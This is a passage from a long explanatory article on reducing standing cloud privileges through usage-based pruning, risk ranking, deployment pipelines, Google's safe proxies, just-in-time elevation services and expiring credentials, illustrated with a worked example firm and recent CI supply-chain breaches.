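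Google Cloud also uses a machine learning model to predict needs that the log doesn't show, based on which permissions people tend to use together. If many users who need permissions A and B also need C, the tool treats C as likely to be necessary for someone who has used only A and B. This should help with common tasks, but probably much less with a firm's own recovery procedure, because Google removes rare usage patterns from the training data to protect customers' privacy.

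A firm that keeps its logs longer could search a whole year itself, but a longer window delays the removal of stale access. If the firm removes a permission only when nobody has used it during the window, the permission stays in place for the length of the window after its last use. For one permission held by 40 engineers, a 90-day delay amounts to 86,400 privilege-hours, and a one-year delay amounts to 350,400. With a one-year window, an engineer who changed teams in January would keep her old access until the following January.

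No single window suits both frequent work and yearly tasks. The firm should use a short window for standing access and, for yearly tasks, make engineers eligible for the permissions that its written recovery plan requires. An engineer who needs a permission that the plan omits has to request it, so the request system shouldn't run on the systems she is trying to recover.

### Ranking access by the damage it can do

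Frequency of use is a poor guide to danger. Barrett and colleagues rate access by the damage it could do in the wrong hands, with these example ratings:

| Class of data | Risk from reading it | Risk from changing it | Risk from access to the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Low | Low | High |
| Sensitive (open only to groups that need it for their work) | Medium to high | Medium | High |
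| Highly sensitive | High | High | High |

Reading sensitive data is rated at least as risky as changing it. No reason is given, but a firm can often repair a bad change from a backup, while it can't undo the theft of a customer list. Infrastructure access is rated high risk in every row, even for public data, presumably because someone who controls the underlying systems can take the service down or get around the limits on reading and changing data.

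They advise firms to define the classes clearly and apply them consistently, and say that some firms need only two or three. The classes must also be narrow enough to help set priorities. Microsoft's 2023 report labels more than half of all cloud permissions high-risk because it counts any that could leak data or disrupt or degrade a service. A firm using this definition would have over 20,000 permissions at the top of its list.

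Teams can also use the ratings to decide which recommendations to act on first. Google Cloud gives the highest priority to roles that expose stored data to the public and the second highest to the broad Owner, Editor and Viewer roles. It ranks most other recommendations well below these.

### The example firm's role

The `operations` role permits 1,200 actions. Over the last 90 days, the 40 engineers together used 60 of them, or 5%. The recovery plan requires five other actions, which the engineers last used seven months ago in the annual exercise. If the firm decided what to remove from the 90-day log alone, it would keep the 60, including the right to delete databases, and remove the five it needs in a disaster.

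The firm therefore also rates the 60 by how much damage each could do. Suppose 12 are high risk, including deleting a database, switching off its deletion protection and changing permissions. The other 48 include looking up settings, reading performance figures and restarting a test server.

| Actions in the role | Number | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Used in 90 days, low or medium risk | 48 | Engineers keep them permanently |
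| Used in 90 days, high risk | 12 | Engineers become eligible for them |
| Needed once a year, for recovery | 5 | Engineers become eligible for them |
| Neither used nor in the recovery plan | 1,135 | The firm removes them |

Engineers now have permanent permission for 48 actions, 4% of the original number. A thief who uses an engineer's credentials at 03:00 can look around the account but can't delete a database without first obtaining a grant. The nightly script's hidden route to the `operations` role now gives it access to 48 low- and medium-risk actions, but the firm should still close that route.

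The 48 remaining actions are still more than any one engineer needs, because they cover the work of 40 people. The firm could split the role by team, but it would then have several roles to maintain. Since the remaining actions are the less dangerous ones, it may reasonably decide that splitting the role isn't worth the effort.

Removing the 1,135 unused actions does not make mistakes less likely. The engineers' 120 manual interventions a month used the actions that the log recorded, so each could still go wrong in the same way. If each carries a 0.1% risk of a major outage, the firm's chance of having one in a year stays at about 76%. The firm can reduce this risk only for the 12 high-risk actions, because engineers must now request them and the firm can often limit a grant to the one resource that the task concerns.

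## Making routine changes through pipelines and narrow tools

The example firm's engineers still perform 120 manual interventions a month in production, and any of these interventions can go wrong. Much of this work is routine, and a firm can move it to a pipeline or to a narrow tool that runs one kind of command for an engineer. Either way, the engineer doesn't need to hold the permission herself.

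### How a change reaches production

Suppose the firm lists its 25 databases in a text file under version control, which records who changed the file, when and how. An engineer who wants to delete `orders-old` removes its entry and proposes the new version. The change then goes through these steps:

1. Automated checks test the proposal. One might reject any change that deletes a database customers have used in the past month.
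2. The pipeline compares the new file with the live account and prints a preview, such as "1 database to delete: orders-old".
3. A second engineer reads the edit and the preview, and approves.
4. The pipeline applies the change. If the change affects many machines, the pipeline starts with a few.
5. The pipeline looks at measurements such as error rates before it continues.
6. If the measurements get worse, the pipeline restores the previous version.

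If she had removed `orders` by mistake, the reviewer could have noticed it in the preview. Even if the reviewer had missed it, the check for recent use would have rejected the change.

Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for configuration files and call the first few machines *canaries*. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* also suggests splitting traffic so that only some customers reach the new version at first. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* warns against making successive changes without "bake time" between them, a wait in which faults can appear.

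Gradual rollout and rollback do little to make a deletion safer. A pipeline can restore an old configuration file in seconds, but it can't undo the deletion of a database, and it can't test the deletion on a small part of a single database first. The firm could have the pipeline shut down `orders-old` for a few days to see whether anything breaks, then take a final snapshot and delete it.

Each step needs a different privilege:

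| Step | Who or what acts | What it may do in production |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The engineer | Nothing |
| Automated checks and preview | A preview role | Read settings and usage figures |
| Review | A second engineer | Nothing |
| Rollout and rollback | A deployment role | Change the resources in the file |
| Health checks | A monitoring role | Read performance figures |

Only the deployment role can change production. Gruntwork's *The CI / CD Pipeline is the only path to prod* describes a firm that works this way, using a continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) pipeline. No individual user has write access to production except a few administrators who set up the pipeline and keep their access for emergencies.

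### Google's Zero Touch Prod and No Persons

According to an article published by USENIX, most Google services in 2014 depended on hand-written sequences of changes, and one team commonly ran tens of services. Zero Touch Prod, the later program behind Google's 13% estimate, allows unchecked manual changes only through an audited emergency route.

Moving unlimited power from people to automation would be dangerous, so Czapiński and Wolafka limit the automation too. Each system may change only the resources it manages. Critical systems must consult a separate safety-check service before they act, and they must make changes at a limited rate. The safety-check service can block the shutdown of a service that still has user traffic, prevent several systems from rebooting a large share of the machines at once, and freeze all changes during an outage. In one of their scenarios, an engineer means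 to shut down a service in an idle cluster but does it in a live one because of a typo or the wrong terminal window. The traffic check would block that command regardless of her intent.

Google (2024) describes a set of controls called No Persons, which removes people's direct access to production. Google's programs run under *production roles*, and a member of a role can read, change or delete all its data and run code with its authority. Under No Persons, engineers are not permanent members of these roles. They normally act through *safe proxies*, services that check policy and then run a limited set of commands for them. Engineers can request temporary membership of a role, but they need a reason and another person's approval. Google audits these requests to find out which missing tool would have made them unnecessary.

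A second set of controls covers the software itself. Binary Authorization for Borg, named after the system that runs programs across Google's machines, checks that production software and its settings come from reviewed code. Czapiński and Wolafka explain that this isn't enough, because an engineer could still shut a service down or return it to an old version with a known security flaw. The old version would pass the check because it was once reviewed.

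Google's account describes a goal that some of its services haven't reached. It says individual services may need more time to adopt the latest controls, but not how many have adopted them.

### Stopping a job through the Tool Proxy

Google's engineers do most administrative work with command-line tools, some of which can shut down a server. Adding logging and safety checks to every tool would have been difficult and expensive. Google instead built the Tool Proxy, a safe proxy that runs the existing tools on the engineers' behalf.

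Google publishes a sample policy for `borg`, the tool that controls jobs on Borg. The policy lets members of a group called `admin` run the tool, provided that someone from a second group, `admin-leads`, approves. It also contains a test, consisting of a command and the answer the policy should give, which can expose a mistake in the policy itself. To stop a job, an engineer types her usual command, `borg kill`, with the proxy's name and address in front. Four things follow:

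1. The proxy logs the request, and it logs each check it makes.
2. It checks that she belongs to `admin`.
3. It waits for someone in `admin-leads` to approve.
4. It runs the command and returns the output to her.

Google also changed its servers to accept administrative actions only from the proxy, except in emergencies. Without that change, an engineer could have connected directly and skipped the approval.

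The sample policy's `any_command = true` setting permits every `borg` command with any options, so the policy limits who can act and which tool they can use, but not which job they can stop. The approver has to catch a wrong job name. A tighter policy could set different rules for different commands. Google (2024) says that its safe proxies can let harmless commands, such as listing resource use, run without approval and require approval for commands that delete files.

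Google argues that the proxy doesn't confer high privileges, because it runs each request on behalf of the person who made it rather than under its own role. This protects against an engineer who tries to misuse the proxy, but less well against someone who has taken it over, because the servers rely on the proxy to identify who made each request. Google lists such a takeover among the drawbacks.

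When a team knows its commands in advance, Google prefers a narrow API, which offers only a few defined operations. It uses safe proxies for teams that can't predict what they will need to run.

### Four ways to update a web server

Automation also needs some way to reach the machines it changes. Barrett and colleagues compare four ways for it to deliver a new configuration file to a group of web servers:

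- *Remote login.* The automation logs in to each server over OpenSSH, a standard remote-access program, writes the file and restarts the web server.
- *Software update.* The firm packages the file as software and sends it through the system that already installs new versions.
- *Single-command login.* The automation still uses OpenSSH, but its key can start only one script, which receives the file, checks it and restarts the web server. OpenSSH calls this option ForceCommand.
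- *Custom receiver.* A small program beside the web server, or code inside it, accepts new configuration files over the network.

| | Remote login | Software update | Single-command login | Custom receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the interface | Large | Varies | Small | Small |
| Ease of auditing | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Ability to express least privilege | Poor | Varies | Good | Good |
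| Already exists | Likely | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Ability to scale | Moderate | Moderate, but reusable | Difficult | Moderate |

Automation often uses remote login because this needs little new code. But the automation can then do anything the web server's account can do, including reading its data or running a different program in its place. A bug in the automation could stop every web server at once, and anyone who stole its credentials would control them all.

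With a single-command login, the log needs to record only the file, because the automation can do nothing except send a file. The drawback is that each new task needs another script and key. That matters at Google's size, but a firm with a handful of routine tasks could manage it easily.

A narrow interface can still accept a malicious file, and the settings in that file may be enough to take over a web server. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that a separate system sign each file, so that an attacker who controls only the delivery automation can't make the servers accept a file of his own. They also suggest an independent rate limiter, which issues a token for each server in the rollout. A bug in the automation is unlikely to also affect the limiter, and the firm can use the same limiter for reboots and software updates.

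### The pipeline's own standing privilege

The deployment role has to be ready at any hour, so it holds its privileges permanently. In the example firm, giving the right to change databases to this one role results in 730 privilege-hours a month, compared with 29,200 when 40 engineers held it. That comparison is fair only if the role's instructions are hard to change. If any of the 40 engineers could edit the instruction file without review, they could all still delete `orders` at any time, and the figure would again be 29,200.

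GitHub also runs pipelines, called workflows, for the projects it hosts. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 projects and classed 99.8% as over-privileged because they could change the project's code. If a pipeline deploys whatever is in the code, being able to change the code is almost the same as being able to change production.

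The 99.8% is the share of workflows that kept GitHub's default. GitHub gave every workflow write access unless its file set other permissions, and only 900 files did. The study didn't compare each workflow's access with its needs, and some workflows have a good reason to write, such as one that records a new version number. The sample also favored projects with such workflows, because it included only those where GitHub's automation account had already created public events such as code changes. The result shows that almost nobody changed the default, which is a problem in itself, but not how many workflows had access they didn't need.

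Later studies give lower figures, but they measure different things. According to *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), 71.2% of workflows set no permissions. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) found in *Granite* that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs from popular projects were over-privileged. A job is a series of workflow steps that share the same permissions, even though many run code written by outsiders. They counted a job as over-privileged if at least one step didn't use all the job's permissions. In the 42 over-privileged jobs they examined most closely, an average of six steps could write, but only one needed to.

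Attackers have exploited this sharing. In March 2025 someone altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, a third-party step that lists changed files, to print its users' credentials in their logs. Moazen and colleagues cite an estimate that 23,000 projects were affected.

### A stolen key at the European Commission

A year later, on 19 March 2026, an attacker obtained a key to an AWS account that the European Commission used to host public websites, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The attacker obtained the key through Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws. The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool* reports that the attackers had altered 76 of the 77 published versions of Trivy's GitHub step, and that the Commission's automated security pipeline downloaded one of the altered versions.

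The key gave management rights over other AWS accounts belonging to the Commission. The attacker used it the same day to search for more secrets and to attach a new access key to an existing user, where it would be harder to spot. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft, and secured the key the next day. By then the attacker had taken about 92 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data concerned websites run for up to 71 clients, at least 29 of them EU bodies outside the Commission. CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had moved into the other accounts, and none of the websites went offline.

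A scanner that reads software and reports flaws doesn't need permission to manage cloud accounts. CERT-EU doesn't explain why the scanner could reach such a powerful key. It advises giving pipeline credentials the minimum permissions and blocking sensitive actions with organisation-wide policies. It also tells firms to request each outside component by its full hash, a fingerprint of the exact code, because an attacker can point a version label, but not a hash, at different code.

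In November 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub accounts to take pipeline secrets and cloud credentials from more than 1,800 projects, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026).

The example firm should therefore give its scans, previews and deployments separate credentials, and run no outside code in the job that holds the deployment credential. Moazen and colleagues point out that separate jobs are more work to maintain because they must pass data to each other explicitly. The deployment role also shouldn't be able to edit permissions, because it could then give itself administrator access.

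Triggers need limits because anyone who can start a workflow can make it do whatever it is set up to do. Koishybayev and colleagues found that about a third of workflows started when somebody proposed a change. On a public project, that person can be a stranger, and the workflow may run their code before anyone has reviewed it. In the example firm, only an approved change should start a deployment.

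Reviewers also hold part of the pipeline's privilege. An engineer who can approve her own changes or rewrite the pipeline's rules without review has the deployment role's powers. The firm should let only a small group approve changes to those rules and prevent anyone from approving their own changes.

### Costs and objections

Google lists maintenance first among the drawbacks of safe proxies. Somebody must also write the proxies' access policies, which can contain mistakes. Google tries to reduce these mistakes with templates and automatically generated settings.

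A proxy or pipeline can also fail when engineers need it most. Google runs several copies of each proxy and requires an emergency contact for every system the proxy depends on. In Czapiński and Wolafka's procedure, if the approval service fails, the engineer contacts the team that runs it or asks to act alone with a stated reason, which should alert the security team. If the proxy fails, the engineer asks for temporary membership of the production group, which restores the direct access that the proxy replaced. The firm must therefore keep an emergency bypass working.

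Even a working pipeline slows repairs. An engineer who knows the fix could type it in a minute, but review, checks and a gradual rollout might take an hour. AWS lists skipping steps through manual emergency workflows as a bad practice, which makes sense because people under pressure make more mistakes. But an hour is a long time when customers can't place orders. A shorter emergency pipeline that keeps the checks but drops the long waits seems better than either the full pipeline or a manual change.

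Czapiński and Wolafka accept that automation makes mistakes too, but claim that these are easier to fix because an engineer corrects a program once, while new people keep joining a team and making the same mistakes. This is persuasive for routine work, but a faulty program can still do damage before anybody corrects it, so they also limit its speed.

Engineers may resist pipelines and narrow tools because they are used to logging in directly. *The Path to Zero Touch Production* (McCarthy, 2024) warns that people and systems come to depend on whatever access they have. It advises firms to build good alternatives first and to make risky access less convenient only at the end. It also recommends tracking repair times and how often engineers use emergency access, so that a firm can tell if it has restricted access too much.

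He also has a more basic objection. He favors Zero Touch Prod as a long-term goal, but thinks it rarely gives a firm the most security for its money. As a rough guide, he accepts administrator access for everyone until a firm has 10 to 20 engineers, and expects separate read, engineer and administrator roles by about 50. The example firm has 40 engineers and should not try to copy Google. It can start with tools for its most frequent tasks and stop when the next tool would cost more than it saves.

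### Work that stays manual

McCarthy estimates that 95% of the time, engineers don't need an interactive session on a production machine, but his slides give no data for the figure. Google's exceptions are a better guide to when engineers still need one. A few of its teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep command-line access, with another person's approval, because safe proxies are impractical for the most complex faults. When engineers investigate such a fault, each command depends on the result of the last, so they can't write out the whole sequence for review in advance.

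A firm also can't rely on a broken pipeline or tool to repair itself. Lockouts are a larger version of this problem, and Google prepares for them by keeping special keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and letting one person use the keys without approval.

In the example firm, pipelines and narrow tools take over 96 of the 120 monthly interventions:

| Task | Interventions a month | New route |
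|---|---|---|
| Changing settings or capacity | 40 | Pipeline |
| Creating or deleting resources | 16 | Pipeline |
| Correcting a customer's record | 28 | Narrow tool that edits one record at a time |
| Restarting a server or a failed job | 12 | Narrow tool with a rate limit |
| Investigating faults and making unusual repairs | 24 | Still by hand |

If each of the 56 pipeline changes takes 15 minutes to review, the firm spends 14 hours a month on reviews, in addition to the time it spends building and maintaining the tools.

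Suppose again that each manual intervention carries a 0.1% risk of a major outage. Cutting these interventions from 120 to 24 a month, or 288 a year, lowers the chance of at least one such outage in a year from about 76% to 1 − 0.999^288, or about 25%. The 25% leaves out the other 96 changes a month, which still carry some risk. If each carries a fifth of the old risk, the chance is about 40%. The remaining 24 interventions are also the least predictable work, so 0.1% is probably too low for them.

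## Granting temporary access on request

Engineers at the example firm still do 24 interventions a month by hand. Some need the 12 high-risk actions that engineers must now request. Granting an extra privilege temporarily on request is called *just-in-time elevation*.

Suppose a fault damages the `orders` database. At 14:00 an engineer plans to restore a copy from a backup, switch the application to the copy and delete the damaged original. Deleting a database is one of the 12 actions, so she asks for a two-hour *grant*, a decision that gives her a stated privilege for a stated time.

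### What happens to a request

Under standing access, a firm usually authorizes a person once and reviews the decision now and then. AWS describes elevation as an extra process that the person goes through each time they need elevated access. The table shows the normal course of a request in Privileged Access Manager, Google Cloud's elevation service, based on its technical reference, *Package google.cloud.privilegedaccessmanager.v1*.

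| State | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Eligible | Nothing yet. An administrator has already written an *entitlement*, a rule that sets who may ask, for which roles, and for how long at most |
| Awaiting approval | Records the engineer's name, reason and requested duration, and notifies the approvers |
| Scheduled | Records who approved the request and waits for the start time |
| Active | Adds the access and records when it did so |
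| Ended | Removes the access when the time runs out and records when |

A request can also end early if an approver denies it, the engineer withdraws it, or somebody revokes the access while it is active. If no approver answers in time, the request lapses. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* gives the limit as 24 hours or the scheduled start time. In TEAM, an elevation program that AWS publishes for its customers to install, the default is three hours, according to AWS's *Administrator Guide*. Without a limit, an approver might grant access on Tuesday morning for a repair that the engineer finished on Monday night.

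In Google Cloud's records, an "expired" grant is a request that nobody answered, so it never gave anyone access. A grant that ran its full time is marked "ended". The word "expired" can therefore mislead anyone who reads the records later.

Most systems can check the engineer's identity again when she activates a role. However, Microsoft's service might not ask for a second factor if she already gave one earlier in the session, according to *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*. A firm that wants a new check for each activation has to configure it separately. Even then, a user who has just signed in again can activate other roles for ten minutes without another prompt.

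### Four ways to turn an approval into access

An approval has no effect in production until the system gives the engineer access. Systems do this in four ways, which differ in what the engineer holds and in what remains if the clean-up fails.

The system can temporarily add an operator to a group or role that already has the privilege. Microsoft's service does this, adding the assignment within seconds and removing it within seconds of the end, according to *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*. The access lasts until the removal succeeds, and the removal may fail. For example, Microsoft's directory does not allow the removal of a group's last active owner. If somebody activates ownership of a group and the only other active owner then leaves, the service retries the removal for 30 days and then stops, and the temporary owner remains an owner, according to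 *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management*.

The system can instead add a temporary rule to the resource's access policy. Google Cloud does this, and the rule contains its own end time, so access should stop even if nothing deletes the rule. However, other tools edit the same policy. Google Cloud warns about Terraform, a program that makes an account match a description in a text file. If a firm lets Terraform control the whole policy, it can overwrite a temporary rule that the file doesn't mention, which could cut off an engineer in the middle of a repair.

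A temporary account exists only for one task. Badman and Kosinski consider such accounts the best fit for high-risk systems and outside contractors, because attackers have no dormant account to steal before or after the task, and the account's record shows exactly what its user did. But temporary accounts take the most work to set up and remove, and if deletion fails, nobody is responsible for the account that remains.

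In a brokered session, a service opens the connection for the engineer, who never sees the credential. AWS (2025) launched such a service for reaching individual servers in April 2025, as part of its Systems Manager product. AWS's *Just-in-time node access using Systems Manager* explains that the engineer first tries to connect and gives a reason. The service checks the firm's policies and connects her, refuses, or asks an approver. If access is approved, it opens the session with a temporary token it creates. The engineer needs permission only to make requests, so her own credentials can't start a session without the service.

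The broker hides its own credential but not anything else on the server. Google, describing its controls on command-line access to production machines, warns that someone with this access could steal other credentials stored there and use them to retain access.

### Google, Google Cloud, Microsoft and AWS compared

Google uses a system called access on demand for its own staff. Google Cloud and Microsoft sell elevation services to customers. For access to whole accounts, AWS offers TEAM, and its *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* also refers customers to products from CyberArk, Okta and others. The table uses TEAM for AWS.

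| System | Access it gives | Longest grant | Who approves | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google access on demand | Membership of a production role | Typically less than a day | Another authorized person | The membership ends |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | Roles on a project, folder or organisation | 7 days | Optional: up to two levels of approvers | The service removes the roles, with the usual delay for policy changes |
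| Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management | A role or group membership | 24 hours for a cloud resource role | Optional: any one of the named approvers | The service removes the assignment within seconds, though some applications react later |
| AWS TEAM | One set of permissions in one account | 8,000 hours | Optional: a member of an approver group, never the requester | TEAM deletes the assignment, though open sessions may continue |

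The longest grants are upper limits, and each firm can set a lower one. TEAM's limit is still strangely high. AWS's *TEAM Policies* allows a maximum anywhere from one hour to 8,000 hours, which is 333 days. A grant that long is effectively standing access, even though the operator has to request it.

Google has the strictest approval rules, and for its more sensitive services the reason for access must refer to an ongoing emergency. The three products let the customer decide whether a role needs approval.

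When a request needs approval, the products differ in how many people must approve it and who they can be. A Microsoft training exercise warns that the first approver to respond decides the request and that a firm can't require two approvals. Google Cloud lets a firm require up to five approvals at each of two levels. TEAM lets an engineer's teammates approve her request, which keeps waits short but means that the approver may be a friend. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* calls approval by teammates a valid approach.

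When temporary access expires, a system must either end the user's work or let it finish, a dilemma that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in every temporary right. BeyondTrust's software for controlling administrator rights on staff computers warns the user five minutes before access expires and again at one minute, then logs her off. AWS's Systems Manager leaves open sessions running when the approved period ends, and AWS advises customers to set a separate limit on session length.

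Logging the engineer off protects better against a thief, but it could interrupt her after she has switched the application to the restored copy and before she has checked that it works. The warnings help only if she can use the last five minutes to reach a safe stopping point or get more time.

### From 29,200 privilege-hours to 48

The firm's 40 engineers once held administrator access around the clock, which came to 29,200 privilege-hours a month. If they had kept all 120 manual interventions but done each under a two-hour grant, the total would have been

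120 grants × 2 hours = 240 privilege-hours a month,

or 0.8% of the original. The 24 interventions that are still manual need 48 privilege-hours, less than 0.2%.

Most of the reduction comes from ending standing access. The change from 240 to 48 is much smaller, but it matters more for preventing mistakes because it removes four-fifths of the occasions on which an engineer works in production with dangerous permissions.

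The 48 privilege-hours cover only engineers. The pipeline's deployment role can change databases for all 730 hours of the month, so automation accounts for nearly all of the privilege-hours that remain.

### How long a grant should last

A grant that is too short interrupts work, and one that is too long leaves access open after the work is done. Suppose that 90 of the 120 interventions finish within an hour and the other 30 take between one and two hours.

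| Length of each grant | Privilege-hours a month | Grants that run out during the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 | 30 |
| 2 hours | 240 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 960 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 2,880 | 0 |

One-hour grants save 90 privilege-hours compared with two-hour grants, or 0.3% of what the firm started with. But they cause 30 engineers a month to lose access partway through a task. If each waits 20 minutes for a new grant, they wait ten hours in total, some of them with a production system half repaired. Two-hour grants seem the better choice for this firm.

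A firm that can't agree on the right length for temporary grants should still start issuing them, because even 24-hour grants would cut the total by 90%. Grants that long would still leave access open overnight, when a thief could use it at 03:00.

Published advice on how long temporary access should last varies, and neither of the two sources below supports its figures with measurements. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Killing Standing Privileges* (2025) suggests 30 to 60 minutes for routine changes, a few hours for maintenance, and longer only with a documented reason. *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), from the security testing firm Compass Security, recommends two to four hours for the most powerful roles and 10 to 12 hours for roles that staff use daily, such as a help desk's role for managing user accounts.

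The recommended durations differ partly because they apply to different kinds of access. Compass Security's 12-hour figure is for people who need a modest privilege all day, and making them request it every hour would mainly teach them to click through the form. The example firm covers such routine needs with its 48 permanent actions, so its temporary grants are only for dangerous and occasional work, which suits the shorter durations.

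If a firm sets a high maximum duration for access, engineers will probably request all of it even when they need less. Compass Security found maximums of more than four hours in many of the organisations it assessed, and users often left the duration unchanged although they could have shortened it. The firm should therefore set the maximum to what a typical task needs and require engineers to give a reason for more.

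In TEAM, an engineer who belongs to several groups gets the longest maximum access time among them, so membership in one group can override a shorter limit set for another. If the firm allows database engineers two hours and the on-call group eight, anyone in both can take eight hours for any task. When the groups' approval rules differ, however, the stricter one applies.

Some organisations do keep grants short. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, a guide for the company's own engineers, shows a sample request for half an hour's access under an entitlement called "daily". Engineers can also end a grant early in Google Cloud, TEAM and BeyondTrust's software. If the firm's engineers all ended their two-hour grants after an hour, the 240 privilege-hours would fall to 120. However, engineers who don't bother to request less time may not bother to end a grant early.

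For planned work, Google Cloud lets an engineer schedule a grant up to seven days ahead. An approver can then review a request for Saturday night's maintenance on Wednesday afternoon, and the access starts only when the maintenance does.

### What a grant should cover

Time limits don't restrict what an engineer can reach while her access is active, so the firm also has to decide how much each grant covers. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends roles named after tasks, such as "rotate database credentials". The example firm could split its 12 high-risk actions into three eligible roles: one for repairing databases, one for servers and networks, and one for changing permissions.

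Having many narrow roles makes it harder to find the right one. In *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*, a discussion on a Google forum, Damian Sztankowski describes a middle ground at a company that manages systems for many customers. Engineers on routine work can request one of five typical entitlements, and an on-call engineer can request only the on-call entitlement. The entitlement with the most powerful network roles is reserved for the network security group. Another participant creates entitlements for each project for finer control.

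The systems also differ in how far a requester can narrow a grant herself. Google Cloud lets her request just the roles and resources she needs from a broader entitlement. In TEAM, she picks one account and one predefined set of permissions, so the set must already include any limit to a particular database.

The example firm could get around this by allowing the database repair role to delete only databases labeled "retired", and letting engineers add that label only through the pipeline, where a second person reviews the change. The engineer repairing `orders` would then need a colleague to confirm the name of the damaged database before she could delete it. This fails if the repair role can also edit labels.

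The role can also be too narrow. An engineer who discovers mid-repair that she needs a permission the role lacks must make a second request while the application is down. The firm can reduce these delays by rehearsing common repairs and adding any missing permissions to the role. For faults nobody has seen before, it may have to grant a broad role for a short time.

### What can still go wrong during a grant

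Elevation reduces the time in which a mistake or a theft can happen, but not the damage that either can do while the grant is active. Suppose at 15:10 the restored copy is running and the engineer accidentally deletes it instead of the damaged original. Her grant is valid, an approver has agreed to the repair, and deletion takes effect at once, so only the rule about labels would stop her.

If each manual intervention carries a 0.1% risk of a major outage, the firm's chance of having one in a year is about 25%, whether engineers hold their access for two hours or all year. Elevation can lower that risk only indirectly, by leading people to use a tool instead because requesting access is a nuisance, or by stopping someone who doesn't realise she is in production, like the developer in Amazon's load balancer outage.

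Reducing the hours of active access should help most against credential theft. With 120 grants a month, each engineer has an active grant for about six of the month's 730 hours, so a thief who tries an engineer's credentials at a random moment has a 0.8% chance of finding an active grant. With 24 grants a month, the chance is below 0.2%.

However, Compass Security points out that Microsoft's service protects only the moment of activation, so a thief who has already stolen a user's session can wait for the user to activate a role and then use it. Badman and Kosinski give 246 days as the time to contain a breach that began with stolen credentials. At 24 grants a month among 40 engineers, each engineer activates a role about five times in that period. The small percentages therefore apply to a thief who acts quickly, not to one who can wait for any of several activations.

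According to Microsoft's documentation, a firm can require a user to activate a role from a company-managed laptop, but she can then use the active role from any other device where she signs in. To prevent that, the firm has to apply the requirement to all of her sign-ins.

### How elevation fails in practice

**Requests become a habit.** If all 40 engineers activated an eight-hour grant on each of 21 working days, they would hold

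40 × 8 × 21 = 6,720 privilege-hours a month,

which is 28 times the 240 the firm expected and 23% of what it started with. Each of those 840 grants would have a reason and an end time. How approvers should judge such requests is a separate matter, but the pattern is easy to see in the records. A privilege that somebody requests every day belongs in a pipeline or a narrow tool, or, if it is harmless, among the permanent actions. For its most sensitive services, Google audits every grant individually, which is feasible because so few occur.

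**Access keeps getting extended.** Microsoft lets administrators make eligibility for a role permanent, and users can request an extension when it has an end date. An engineer who changes teams could stay eligible for her old team's roles for years. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that on 29 November 2026 AWS previewed IAM Credential Broker, which fetches credentials for outside systems on behalf of programs and AI agents. After a user approves access once, the service renews it in the background without asking again, so that an agent can finish its task. This is convenient for a job that runs all night, but it leaves access with no clear end if the task has none.

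**Eligible roles are too broad.** AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations* warns that TEAM doesn't check whether the roles offered through it are sensible. A firm could make 40 engineers eligible for AdministratorAccess, and its privilege-hours would fall as much as if it had offered a narrow role. Compass Security often finds that a firm requires requests for its best-known administrator role but leaves other powerful roles permanently assigned.

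The right to change permissions is the most dangerous one to grant, because its holder can use two hours of it to give herself permanent access. Google Cloud permanently flags a grant if anyone alters its temporary rule from outside the service, and states that it can no longer determine what access the user has. Adding a separate rule for the same user might not trigger the flag, so the firm should put the right to change permissions in its own role and review every use.

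TEAM depends on AWS services that run in one region, and AWS warns that TEAM might be unavailable if that region has a problem. Engineers would then be unable to get the permissions they need for the recovery. A request can also stall because the approver is asleep.

Firms therefore keep an emergency route, often called *break-glass* access. Google Cloud suggests entitlements that selected responders can activate without waiting for approval. These help when approvers are unavailable, but not when the service that grants access is down. For that case, the firm needs access that doesn't depend on the service, such as an emergency account with a permanent assignment. Compass Security accepts permanent assignments only for accounts of this kind. Badman and Kosinski recommend heavy logging, a tight time limit and immediate alerts so that the emergency route doesn't become the normal one.

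TEAM can grant engineers temporary access because it has standing permission to assign people to permission sets in all of the firm's accounts except the central management account. AWS strongly recommends running TEAM in a dedicated account and restricting who can access that account.

A flaw in the service can also defeat the approval step for everyone. AWS's *Issue with Temporary elevated access management (TEAM)* (2025) disclosed that a user could alter a valid request and fake its approval. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.2.2, but customers run their own copies, so each had to install the update.

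The people who set the rules have similar power. In Microsoft's service, people who manage the sign-in policies can weaken or remove the conditions for activating a role, and Microsoft advises treating them as highly privileged. Suppose three people at the example firm can edit the entitlements. Any of them can make herself eligible for any role, with no approver, at any hour. Together they hold 3 × 730 = 2,190 privilege-hours a month, about nine times the 240 that all 120 interventions would need. The firm can reduce this by sending entitlement changes through the pipeline, where somebody else must review them.

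## Issuing credentials that are narrow and expire

A grant is a record in the access system, but databases and servers check only the credential that the engineer's tools present. Suppose an approver lets an engineer delete `orders-old` between 14:00 and 15:00, and the system gives her the password of a shared administrator account. The grant covers one action on one database for one hour, but she can delete any database until somebody changes the password. To enforce the grant's limits, the firm has to build them into the credential or keep the credential away from her.

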